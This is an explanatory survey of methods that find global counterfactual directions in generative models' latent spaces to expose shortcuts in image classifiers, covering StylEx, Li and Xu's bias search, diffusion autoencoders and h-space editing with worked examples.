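# Global counterfactual directions: summarizing an image classifier's shortcuts across a dataset

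## From explaining one prediction to explaining a classifier over a dataset

A global counterfactual direction is a single edit that, when applied to every image in a dataset, changes an image classifier's prediction for most of the images. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) introduced the term. The idea grew out of counterfactual explanation, a family of methods that look for a small, realistic change to one image that would have changed the classifier's prediction. Both help users find out which features a classifier uses, because a neural network does not come with a list of them and sometimes uses the wrong ones.

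### Shortcuts

Take a classifier with the job of telling whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. Researchers usually train it on CelebA, a collection of some 200,000 celebrity photographs. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the counts for the training images, which are lopsided:

| | Blond | Not blond |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 |
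| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 |

About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A network that learned only "men are not blond" would classify about 98% of the men correctly without using any information about their hair.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on this task and measured its accuracy on each of the four groups. It classified 94.8% of all test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group. A gender-based rule misclassifies blond men, who are too rare to lower the average much. *HSFM* (2026) counts 180 of them among the test images, compared with 2,480 blond women. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the network classified 99.9% of the training images correctly even in its worst group.

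If the network does use gender in this way, gender is a *shortcut*, a feature the classifier relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected many cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Networks that recognised cows on grass failed on cows at the beach. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and got much of its accuracy from that hospital's pneumonia rate. They concede that which decision rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", so whether a feature belongs to the meaning of a label is a human judgement that no measurement on the network can replace. Other communities write about spurious correlations, or about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to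 do arithmetic by picking up signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), treat these as names for one problem.

Sagawa and colleagues could find the group the classifier did poorly on because they already suspected that gender mattered and had a gender label for every photograph. Most datasets have no labels for the shortcut feature, and often nobody suspects it.

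### The counterfactual loss

A counterfactual explanation is a small, realistic edit of one image that changes the classifier's decision. The viewer learns what mattered by comparing the two pictures, so they don't need to suspect a particular feature beforehand. For example, a classifier for blond hair should change its decision when a woman's hair is edited to brown. But if adding a beard changes the decision while her hair stays just as fair, the classifier is using gender. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues found both kinds of edit for a classifier trained on CelebA's "blond" label. Some edits changed the hair colour, and others changed the male or female features of the face.

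Many methods search for the edit by minimising a quantity called the counterfactual loss:

L_CF(x′) = f(x′) + λ · s(x, x′)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the edited one. f(x′) is the classifier's score for the class it gave the original. The score is positive if the classifier still chooses that class and negative if its decision has changed. s(x, x′) is a perceptual distance, which measures how different the two images look to a person. The number λ weights this distance against the score, so an extra unit of visible difference is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ.

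If λ is too large, the search can select an edit that leaves the classifier's decision unchanged. As a made-up example, suppose a photograph has a score of 1. Darkening the hair slightly brings the score to 0.2 at a distance of 0.1, and darkening it a lot brings the score to −0.4 at a distance of 0.4. With λ = 1, the losses are 0.3 for the slight edit and 0 for the strong one, so the search selects the strong edit and the decision changes. With λ = 4, the losses are 0.6 and 1.2, so it selects the slight edit and the photograph is still classified as blond. Sobieski and Biecek saw this problem when they tried seven values of λ between 0.0625 and 4. The decision changed at values of 1 and below, but at 2 and 4 the search returned an image that was still in its original class.

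For s, the usual choice is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). LPIPS compares the internal activations of a network trained to recognise objects. Comparing pixels directly works badly because blurring, for instance, looks like a large change but alters the pixel values only a little. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, LPIPS feeds both images through the network and reads off the activations at certain layers (five in VGG16, a common choice). It then scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages it over width and height, and adds up the layers.

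The weights come from 484,000 human judgements collected by Zhang and colleagues. For each judgement, a person saw two distorted versions of an image patch and picked the one closer to the original. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, partly because the researchers wanted people to judge low-level similarity rather than meaning. LPIPS is therefore a decent gauge of how much a picture has changed, but there is less reason to trust it to compare differences in meaning, such as whether a moustache changes a face more than a suntan does.

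The loss has no term for realism, so a faint pattern of pixel noise can flip the classifier while a viewer comparing the two images sees no difference. Bender and colleagues add an explicit constraint to the problem. They seek the x′ closest to x that has a negative score and lies on the data manifold, which roughly means that it could pass for an image from the same source as the real ones. In practice, the constraint is enforced with a generative model that has learned to produce images of one kind, such as faces, and the search considers only images that this model can generate.

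### A thousand explanations are not a summary

A counterfactual explains one prediction, so it is a *local* explanation. A *global* explanation describes how a classifier behaves over a dataset. An auditor could try to build a global explanation from local ones by producing counterfactuals for a thousand faces, but would then have to look at a thousand pairs of pictures, name what changed in each and keep a tally. In one pair the hair might be darker, in another the jaw might be wider, and in a third the hair, lipstick and background might all have changed a little. A colleague doing the same work would probably end up with a different tally.

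Counting the changes seen in counterfactual pairs does not reliably show how many images a feature matters for, even if the observer identifies every change correctly. One image usually has several counterfactuals, and which of them a search returns depends on the method and partly on chance. Bender and colleagues found that a smile classifier's score could be lowered either by covering the smile with heavy make-up or by drawing a black outline around the face without touching the smile. They point out that several earlier methods get variety only from random factors in the search. So if 50 out of 1,000 pairs show a change of gender, gender might still matter for nearly all the faces rather than 5% of them, because the search may have found edits to hair colour more easily.

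Delzer and Bender mention other global methods. Some synthesise an image with the highest possible score for a class, and others measure how sensitive a classifier is to a concept that a person has defined beforehand. The synthetic image gives an idea of what the network treats as typical of a class, but it does not explain any decision about a real photograph. Measuring sensitivity to a concept still requires somebody to suspect that concept first.

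### Latent codes, directions and flip rate

The alternative is to make one edit and apply it to every image. In pixels this is hopeless, since the pixels that show hair in one photograph show a wall in another. A generative model offers a better place to do it. Many such models represent an image by a vector of numbers, its *latent code* z, from which they can redraw it. A *direction* d is a fixed vector of the same length, and the edit consists of adding it:

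z′ = z + α · d

The model then generates a new image from z′. The *step size* α sets how far the code moves. In a well-organised latent space, adding the same d to the codes of different faces makes the same kind of edit to each, such as adding a smile wherever the mouth is.

The *flip rate* is the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit. If a classifier changes its answer for 960 of 1,000 edited images, the flip rate is 96%. Images can share a direction but need different step sizes, since a face far from the classifier's decision boundary may need a larger α than a face close to it. Choosing the best α for each image gives a flip rate at least as high as using one α for all images, so readers need to know which method was used before comparing two published rates.

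### How a diffusion model draws an image, and redraws a real one

Much of the recent work uses a diffusion model as its generator. Training such a model involves adding noise to real images. The noisy version of an image x₀ at step t is x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε, where ε is random Gaussian noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, step T, when almost nothing of the image is left. A neural network receives x_t and t and learns to predict ε. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, x_T. The network predicts the noise, and subtracting that prediction gives a rough estimate of a clean image. The sampler mixes this estimate with slightly less noise than before to get x_(T−1), and repeats the procedure until no noise remains. In the original version, this took 1,000 steps.

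That version also adds fresh random noise at each step, so the same x_T leads to a different picture every time and, according to *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022), no single latent space exists. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) removed the randomness with a sampler, DDIM, that works with an already trained network. At each step, DDIM puts back the noise that the network has just predicted, scaled down for the next step. The starting noise then fully determines the image, and the steps can also be run backwards. This reverse process, DDIM inversion, starts from a real photograph and adds the noise that the network predicts, a little at a time, until it reaches x_T. Sampling from the recovered x_T reproduces the photograph with a very small error, which arises because each backward step has to use the network's prediction for the current image instead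 of the prediction for the noisier image it has yet to reach. The recovered noise is a latent code with as many numbers as the image itself, which is 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

### Three claims to keep apart

Papers on shared directions tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- One direction flips many predictions.
- The direction changes the same visible attribute in each image.
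- That attribute is a shortcut.

The flip rate measures how many predictions change but does not describe the edit. Sobieski and Biecek report one direction that changed the predicted age class for 96.0% of the faces they tested, yet they found it difficult to name a single attribute that it changed in every image. In their examples, the same vector altered a woman's skin and mouth area, but mostly the upper lip on two men. Calling all of these changes "signs of age" would only repeat the label.

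Even if a direction makes the same visible change in every image, that change may be what the label means rather than a shortcut. A direction that turns blond hair brown should flip a blond-hair classifier's prediction nearly every time, and an auditor should worry if it doesn't, while one that adds a beard without changing the hair should flip no predictions. In a bad classifier, both directions could have the same flip rate. The distinction is less clear for age. Sobieski and Biecek guess that the upper lip matters because older people in the photographs more often have moustaches, and whether that makes a moustache a shortcut or a fair clue to age seems to depend on what the classifier is for.

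For the blond-hair classifier, the training counts show that gender predicts the label, and hardly anyone would say that being a woman is part of what "blond" means. To establish that gender is a shortcut, we still have to show that the classifier responds to gender when the hair stays the same. An *entangled* direction, such as one that both adds a beard and darkens the hair, cannot show this however many predictions it flips, because either change could be responsible.

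## 2021: The first shared edits, found in the latent space of GANs

An auditor who wants to separate the effect of a beard from that of darker hair needs edits that each change a single feature, the same one in every image. In 2021, two research groups looked for such edits in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

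Both groups used generators from the StyleGAN family. StyleGAN2 first converts the random vector into another vector, w. Each convolution layer then uses w to compute a list of numbers, called style parameters, that scale the layer's channels up or down. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2021) studied the space of all the style parameters, called StyleSpace, and found coordinates that each control one visible attribute. Changing one coordinate is a special case of moving along a direction, where the vector d has a 1 in that coordinate's position and 0s everywhere else.

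### StylEx: training a generator around the classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, used this finding to build a system called StylEx. An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns what the photographs look like without any information about the classifier. If the classifier detects an eye disease from a few small spots on the retina, the generator may never learn to draw those spots, in which case no edit in its latent space can show that they matter.

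StylEx therefore trains a new generator with the classifier in the loop. For each training image x:

1. An encoder E converts x into a vector, w = E(x).
2. The classifier C processes x, and StylEx appends its output C(x) to w.
3. The generator G computes its style parameters from this longer vector and draws a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
4. The discriminator and the classifier both process x′.

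The encoder and generator learn to make the following loss small, while the discriminator trains alongside them:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is the usual GAN loss, which is low when x′ passes for a real image, and L_reg is a regularisation term from StyleGAN2. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the sum of the pixel difference between x and x′, their LPIPS distance, and the difference between E(x) and E(x′).

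The last term, L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's outputs for the two images. It is zero if the classifier gives both images the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities diverge. Suppose the classifier gives a face a 90% probability of being old. If it gives the reconstruction 89%, the loss is about 0.0005, and if it gives 60%, the loss is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. Leaving a spot out of a reconstructed retina image barely affects the pixel difference, but it can make this term large.

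Appending C(x) to w makes every style parameter partly a function of the classifier's output, so more of the coordinates should vary with the predicted class. The loss doesn't reward the generator for confining an attribute to one coordinate, but StyleGAN2 tends to separate attributes this way anyway, and Lang and colleagues rely on that.

### AttFind: searching the coordinates

Once the generator is trained, a search called AttFind looks for style coordinates that raise the classifier's score for a chosen class y. It starts from images that the classifier assigns to another class.

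1. Change one coordinate of one image by a fixed amount, regenerate the image and record how much the score for y rises. The score is the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability.
2. Do this for every coordinate, in both directions, on every image.
3. Average each effect over the images. Discard a coordinate if moving it either way raises the average score, because its effect is inconsistent.
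4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
5. Set aside the images whose score this edit raised by more than a threshold t. AttFind treats them as explained.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until M coordinates have been found or no images are left.

This made-up example uses four faces that a classifier labels as young. The table shows how much each edit raises the score for "old". It includes only the better direction of each coordinate, and the threshold t is 1.

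| | Coordinate 1 (+) | Coordinate 2 (+) | Coordinate 3 (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Face B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Face C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Face D | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average, all four | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average, C and D only | – | 0.1 | 1.1 |

AttFind picks coordinate 1 first and sets aside faces A and B. Coordinate 2 has almost no effect on the two remaining faces, so AttFind picks coordinate 3 second. Ranking the coordinates by their average over all four faces would have put coordinate 2 second, although it works on the same faces as coordinate 1. "Explained" only means that the score rose by more than t, so face A might still count as young after the edit.

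The coordinates that matter most on average may not matter most for a given image. To explain a single prediction, Lang and colleagues either rank the coordinates by their effect on that image or add the most influential remaining one at each step until the prediction flips. On one diseased leaf, three edits that each had a small effect flipped the prediction when combined.

### Flip rates for up to ten edits at once

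Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. For six of these classifiers, they measured how many predictions flipped on 1,000 random images when they changed up to ten of the top coordinates together. They also ran AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and tried an older selection method from Wu and colleagues, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the classes.

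| Classifier | AttFind, StylEx generator | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Older selection, ordinary StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The 93.9% flip rate for perceived age was reached with up to ten edits per face, so it is not comparable with the 96.0% that Sobieski and Biecek report for one direction. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten edits were not enough, and it took 40 to flip 94% of those images. A seventh classifier, for 200 bird species, has example edits but no flip rate.

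Comparing the columns shows that nearly all the gain on faces came from AttFind, and that training the generator around the classifier added less than one percentage point. On retinal scans, the gain depended on that training. Without it, the generator drew only healthy retinas, so there was no disease for an edit to add or remove.

### Could people recognise the edits?

Lang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants. Each participant watched two animations of one edit, then picked which of two more animations showed the same edit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For perceived gender, participants were right 96% of the time with StylEx and 78.3% with the older selection method. The corresponding figures were 98.3% and 85% for perceived age, 93.3% and 65% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% and 91% for leaves.

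A different group then described each edit in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. People's descriptions of a given coordinate had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, and for fewer than half of the coordinates from the older method.

*[Re] Explaining in Style* (Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) repeated both studies with 30 people each and got similar results: 94% for gender and 97.8% for age. Its age study reused the original team's published animations, so it confirms that people can recognise those edits but not that a newly trained StylEx would find edits as clear. Another problem is that the naming task asked only for the most prominent change. If an edit adds glasses and also slightly ages the skin, people will write "glasses", and the entanglement goes unrecorded.

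### Did StylEx expose a shortcut?

On medical and plant images, the top edits mostly matched what the labels mean, which is reassuring about the classifiers but doesn't reveal a shortcut. Lang and Mosseri (2022) report in *Introducing StylEx* that the edits for the retina classifier included hard exudates, a well-known sign of the disease, and the edits for the leaf classifier included rot.

The glasses are a better candidate for a shortcut, since wearing them doesn't change a person's age. Still, the label was *perceived* age, and glasses may well make a person look older. Outsiders also can't check how often glasses and age went together in the training data. The photographs came from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces with no official age labels, and van de Geijn and colleagues could not find out where the labels came from. Lang and Mosseri write that the method "explains a classifier,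 not reality". They suggest that its edits could reveal biases and guide the collection of extra training images, but they report no case of anyone using them this way.

StylEx showed that a classifier responds to a nameable attribute, and left people viewing the edits to judge whether it should. Later studies gave that job to panels of experts. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025), which has a similar aim, starts from a list of attributes written by the language model GPT-4. A stricter test would be to plant a shortcut in a classifier and see whether a method finds it.

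### Li and Xu: optimising a direction for its effect

Li and Xu (2021) ran that test in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*. They call an attribute biased if varying it changes the classifier's prediction while everything else in the image stays the same, including the target attribute, which the classifier is supposed to predict.

Instead of searching through coordinates, they optimise a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the latent space in two. Earlier work on face editing had found that a hyperplane can separate the latent codes of, say, young faces from those of old ones. Crossing it at right angles, along its normal vector w_b, then changes the age of the face. That work used age labels to find the hyperplane. Li and Xu have no labels for an attribute that nobody has thought of, so they use the classifier's reactions instead:

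1. Start with a random hyperplane and a random latent code z, and move z onto the hyperplane.
2. Take N evenly spaced steps along w_b, from one side of the hyperplane to the other, and generate an image at each step. For faces, N was 6.
3. Give the images to the classifier and record its probabilities p₁ to p_N.
4. Adjust the hyperplane by gradient descent to reduce the total variation loss:

L_V = −log [ (1/(N−1)) · Σ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ| ]

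The loss is low when the probability changes a lot from one image to the next. If a gender classifier's probability of "male" is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 across the row, the average change is 0.14 and the loss is about 2.0. If the average change is only 0.02, the loss is about 3.9.

Used alone, this loss has an obvious and useless solution. The best way to change a gender classifier's prediction is to turn men into women. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty for overlap with the normal vector w_t of the target attribute, and with the normal vectors w_k of any attributes that the user already knows about:

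L = L_V + λ · (w_b · w_t + Σ_k w_b · w_k)

These dot products are zero when the vectors are perpendicular. Under the formula as written, a vector pointing the opposite way would also score well, even though it would change the same attribute in reverse, but the directions found for faces are almost perpendicular to the target. The user needs labels to find w_t and the w_k, but not for the attribute the search is meant to discover.

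### The planted biases

For the test with a known answer, Li and Xu used two collections of simple images, SmallNORB (toys photographed from many angles) and dSprites (drawn shapes). They trained each classifier on a skewed sample. In one case, they overrepresented large hearts relative to small squares, so that a classifier for shape would also respond to size. They created 480 combinations of target, planted bias and generator. The generators in this test were variational autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder, and their latent code had only ten numbers.

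They then computed the cosine of the angle between the discovered direction and the true direction of the planted bias, ignoring its sign. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the two are perpendicular.

| | Match with the planted bias | Overlap with the target |
|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB, Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| SmallNORB, best rival on match | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| dSprites, Li and Xu | 0.17 | 0.13 |
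| dSprites, best rival on match | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Li and Xu judge the methods by the difference between the two columns, and theirs has the largest. But its match with the planted bias is poor. In a space of ten dimensions, a random direction has an average match of about 0.26 with any fixed direction, so on average their method came no closer to the planted bias than chance would. It did stay away from the target. The cosine may be too harsh a measure, since some of the ten numbers may hardly affect the image. In one dSprites example the match was just 0.05, yet the images changed from a heart to an ellipse, which was the planted attribute. Even so, the figures are weak evidence that the method recovers a bias.

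On SmallNORB, the discovered directions changed the classifier's probability by 0.13 per step on average, compared with 0.06 for the true direction of the bias and 0.05 for that of the target. They explain that the discovered directions still change both attributes at once. This seems likely to be a general problem, because a search that rewards changes in the prediction favors directions that combine all the features affecting it. The direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to be entangled.

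### Faces, cats and bedrooms

The results on faces were better. Li and Xu examined two gender classifiers, using StyleGAN generators with 512-number codes. Nobody knew the classifiers' true biases, so they tested four candidates (age, smile, glasses and pose) and treated the one with the largest effect on the classifier as the right answer. Their method's average match was 0.06 for the classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for the one trained on FFHQ, while a random direction would average about 0.035 in a space this large. The overlap with gender was 0.002.

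When they added all four candidates to the penalty, the search found a lighting direction and one they call "bald or hair length". The second direction changed how bald the men were and how long the women's hair was, so even a sensibly named direction may not make the same visible change in every image. The lighting direction was entangled, since it also altered beards in some pictures.

For other subjects, they used generators that each produce images of only one subject. A cat generator cannot turn a cat into a dog, so they dropped the penalty. The cat classifier's confidence varied with the shade of the fur, the tower classifier's with whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the bedroom classifier's with the number of beds. An auditor probably wouldn't have thought to test for these.

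Ten people named the changes without knowing which method had produced the images. In one face experiment, 68% of their answers were baldness or hair length. In another, the most common answer was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude.

Li and Xu give no flip rates, and many of the changes they show would not count as flips. In one row of faces the probability of "male" falls from 1.00 to 0.90, and in another from 0.48 to 0.35. They argue that even a small change is unfair if it comes from an irrelevant attribute, and that it matters whenever a system ranks images by score or uses a threshold other than 0.5. I think they are right about fairness, but a small average response is harder to interpret as evidence that the classifier relies on the feature.

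### What these methods cost

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, because the classifier's output is part of the training loss. The original team told van de Geijn and colleagues, who were replicating the work, that training took about a week on eight GPUs. The team could not release the training code because it depended on internal software, so van de Geijn and colleagues wrote their own version and tried it on 32-by-32-pixel images of handwritten eights and nines. Training took nine hours even on these small images, and some runs never learned to reconstruct the digits.

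Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) also had to rebuild the training procedure for a second replication with the same title. They trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution, and their results, including a study with 54 people, broadly supported the original claims. But they also found that image quality got worse as more attributes changed, so some of the predictions counted in the flip rates above may have flipped after ten edits partly because the image no longer looked real.

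Li and Xu avoid training a generator by using ones that others had already trained. Both methods still require white-box access, because StylEx sends gradients through the classifier while training the generator, and Li and Xu do so while optimising the hyperplane. AttFind on its own needs only the classifier's outputs, so an auditor with black-box access could run it on an ordinary StyleGAN2. Judging by the flip rates, this would work well for faces but fail for retinas.

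The remaining weakness concerns real photographs. Li and Xu never edit one. They sample random codes, so their results describe the classifier's behaviour on generated faces. StylEx has an encoder, but when van de Geijn and colleagues ran new FFHQ photographs through the released model, the reconstructions were blurred. The KL loss encourages reconstructions that get the same classifier score as the originals, but not necessarily for the same reasons. If the blur removes a detail that the classifier uses and the generator adds another to compensate, the score stays the same, but the explanation describes the reconstruction rather than the original photograph.

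## 2022-2023: Diffusion models acquire latent spaces with shared directions

A diffusion model can use DDIM inversion to reconstruct a real photograph almost unchanged, so an auditor would avoid the blurred reconstructions that StylEx produces. But the noise code that inversion recovers, x_T, has as many dimensions as the image, and an ordinary diffusion model has no compact code in which one vector makes the same edit in every image.

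### What is wrong with the noise code

*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the noise code x_T carries little meaning because each number stays tied to a pixel. The formula for adding noise still gives the image a small weight at step T, so x_T keeps a faint trace of the image, with every pixel in its original position. Blending the noise codes of two real faces produced intermediate images that kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person.

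Directions can still be found in this space, but finding them can take many examples. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) computed a smile direction by averaging the differences between the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. This took more than 200 examples with x_T, but only a few in h-space, a latent space inside the denoising network described later in this section.

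### Diffusion autoencoders: a short code for meaning and a long one for detail

Preechakul and colleagues presented their remedy, the diffusion autoencoder (DiffAE), at a conference in 2022. It adds a second network, the semantic encoder, and trains it together with the denoising network:

1. The encoder compresses a clean image x₀ into the semantic code z_sem, a vector of 512 numbers.
2. The training procedure adds noise ε to x₀, which gives x_t.
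3. The denoising network takes x_t, t and z_sem, and predicts ε.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error:

L = Σ_t E‖ε_θ(x_t, t, z_sem) − ε‖²

The encoder learns to put whatever helps most with denoising into z_sem, even though this loss has no term for meaning. When x_t is almost pure noise, the denoising network can predict much better if z_sem indicates, say, an elderly man with glasses facing left. z_sem has only 512 numbers, which are too few to describe every strand of hair.

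The semantic code enters the denoising network through adaptive group normalization (AdaGN). Ordinary group normalization rescales the activations m in each group of channels to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. AdaGN then rescales them again:

AdaGN(m, t, z_sem) = z_s · (t_s · GroupNorm(m) + t_b)

A small network computes t_s and t_b from the timestep. A matrix multiplication plus a constant turns z_sem into z_s, a vector with one number per channel. StyleGAN2's style parameters also scale whole channels, so in both models the short code acts on the entire image rather than on one region.

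Training doesn't use the noise code x_T. To encode a photograph after training, the user computes z_sem, then obtains x_T by running DDIM inversion with z_sem supplied at every step. Since z_sem encodes much of the image, x_T mainly encodes what z_sem leaves out. Sampling with both codes reconstructs the photograph.

### How much each code carries

Preechakul and colleagues trained the models on FFHQ faces and tested them on 30,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, at 128 by 128 pixels. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

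| Model | Numbers in the code | LPIPS | Mean squared pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, short code | 512 | 0.168 | 0.016 |
| StyleGAN2, longer code | 7,168 | 0.114 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary diffusion model with DDIM | 49,152 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| DiffAE, z_sem with random noise as x_T | 512 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| DiffAE, both codes | 49,664 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |

Reconstructions from z_sem alone were perceptually almost as close to the originals as those from an ordinary diffusion model with a code 96 times longer. A version with only 64 numbers in z_sem had an LPIPS of 0.162, about the same as StyleGAN2 with 512 numbers.

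To find out what each code controls, they kept a face's z_sem fixed and drew several random noise codes x_T. Fine details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth varied, but the person stayed recognisably the same. Changing z_sem produced a different person, with a different face shape and lighting. This split is convenient for faces but may be less so for medical images, because if a classifier relies on a texture so fine that only x_T encodes it, editing z_sem cannot reveal that.

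A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a meaningful code either. Preechakul and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on faces could reconstruct a photograph of a horse reasonably closely. The reconstruction relied on the noise code, in which details of the horse were visible. They warn that the codes of such unfamiliar images may no longer support interpretation or editing.

The reported throughput implies that training the 256-pixel face model takes about 26 days on four GPUs, which is more computing time than StylEx's week on eight GPUs. But the training does not use a classifier, so an auditor can reuse one autoencoder for any number of classifiers.

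### Editing along the weights of a linear classifier

To find a direction for an attribute, Preechakul and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the semantic codes of labelled photographs from CelebA-HQ. The regression computes a score w · z + b, which is positive if the attribute is probably present. The score rises fastest in the direction of the weight vector w, so they used w as the editing direction. They kept x_T unchanged and decoded z′ = z + s · w.

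In their measurements of edit quality, they chose a different step size for each image i, so that every face would end up with the attribute to the same degree:

s_i = (median − b − z_i · w) / (w · w)

Here "median" is the middle score among real photographs that have the attribute. Suppose the median for smiling is 3 and w · w is 4. A face with a score of −2 needs a step of 5/4 = 1.25, while a face with a score of 1 needs a step of 0.5.

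The logistic regressions also measure how well a linear function of the code predicts each attribute. Their average AUROC across 40 attributes was 0.925 on z_sem and 0.891 on the short StyleGAN2 code. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

A face-recognition network measured how well the edits preserved a person's identity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.98 for wavy hair, compared with 0.85 for StyleGAN2, and 0.62 for gender, compared with 0.42. On four of the five attributes tested, the edited images were also statistically closer than StyleGAN2's to real photographs with the attribute. The exception was gender, where the higher similarity may only mean that the edits changed the faces less.

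Sobieski and Biecek list these globally consistent linear directions, for hairstyle and many other facial attributes, among the useful properties of the z_sem space. They later searched that space for directions of their own.

Preechakul and colleagues trained a network to tell edited faces from real photographs, and it was right between 92% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the number of sampling steps. The researchers judged the edits realistic, but the images contained traces that the network could detect. A classifier under audit could respond to these traces too. Comparing each edited image with an unedited reconstruction, instead of with the photograph, would remove part of this problem.

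### h-space: a latent space inside a network that already exists

A DiffAE requires training a new generative model. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found a way to edit images with pretrained diffusion models without changing their weights. They tried it on models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

The denoising network is usually a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image step by step while adding channels, and its second half enlarges it again. The smallest layer in the middle is the bottleneck, and its activations at step t are h_t. Kwon and colleagues call the space of these activations h-space. (The h-directions in *Global Counterfactual Directions* come from a Hessian matrix and have nothing to do with it.)

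An edit adds a shift Δh_t to h_t, which changes the noise that the network predicts. Where this changed prediction goes matters a great deal. Each DDIM step consists of two terms:

x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ) / √a_t

D_t = √(1 − a_(t−1)) · ε_θ

P_t is the estimate of the clean image, obtained by removing the predicted noise ε_θ. D_t puts predicted noise back for the next step. The asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) of Kwon and colleagues uses the shifted activations in P_t and the original ones in D_t:

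x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · P_t(h_t + Δh_t) + D_t(h_t)

If both terms received the shift, most of its effect would cancel. Suppose the shift changes the predicted noise by Δε. Putting this into both terms changes x_(t−1) by

[√(1 − a_(t−1)) − √a_(t−1) · √(1 − a_t) / √a_t] · Δε

When a_t = 0.50 and a_(t−1) = 0.51, the change in D_t contributes +0.700 · Δε and the change in P_t contributes −0.714 · Δε, leaving −0.014 · Δε. Shifting only P_t leaves the full −0.714 · Δε, which is about 50 times as large.

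The cancellation is not complete, however. Haas and colleagues put the shift into both terms for all their main results and still got clear edits. They report that Asyrp amplifies an edit, but that a larger shift without Asyrp gives very similar pictures. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that less of the shift cancels when a sampler takes fewer, longer steps. If a_t goes from 0.50 to 0.60, for example, −0.142 · Δε remains, ten times as much as before. Small changes can also add up over many steps. Without Asyrp, the U-Net runs once per step instead of twice.

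As *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes the procedure, Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only in the early, noisy steps, from T down to a step called t_edit. They then sample as usual, adding a little fresh noise in the last steps to improve image quality.

### Does one shift work everywhere?

Kwon and colleagues describe their shifts with a text prompt and optimise them using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. They list homogeneity, linearity, robustness and consistency across timesteps as properties of h-space. According to Haas and colleagues, these properties mean in practice that the same Δh_t has the same effect on different images, its size controls the strength of the edit, and adding several shifts together makes all of their changes at once.

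Their own experiments support this. They subtracted the activations of an unsmiling person from those of a smiling one and added a fifth of the difference to a third person's activations, which made that person smile. They also stacked four directions on the same face, changing the expression, then the pose, then the age, and then adding glasses. Directions computed at one timestep had sensible effects when applied at all timesteps. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it shows that these properties hold often enough to be useful but gives no failure rate.

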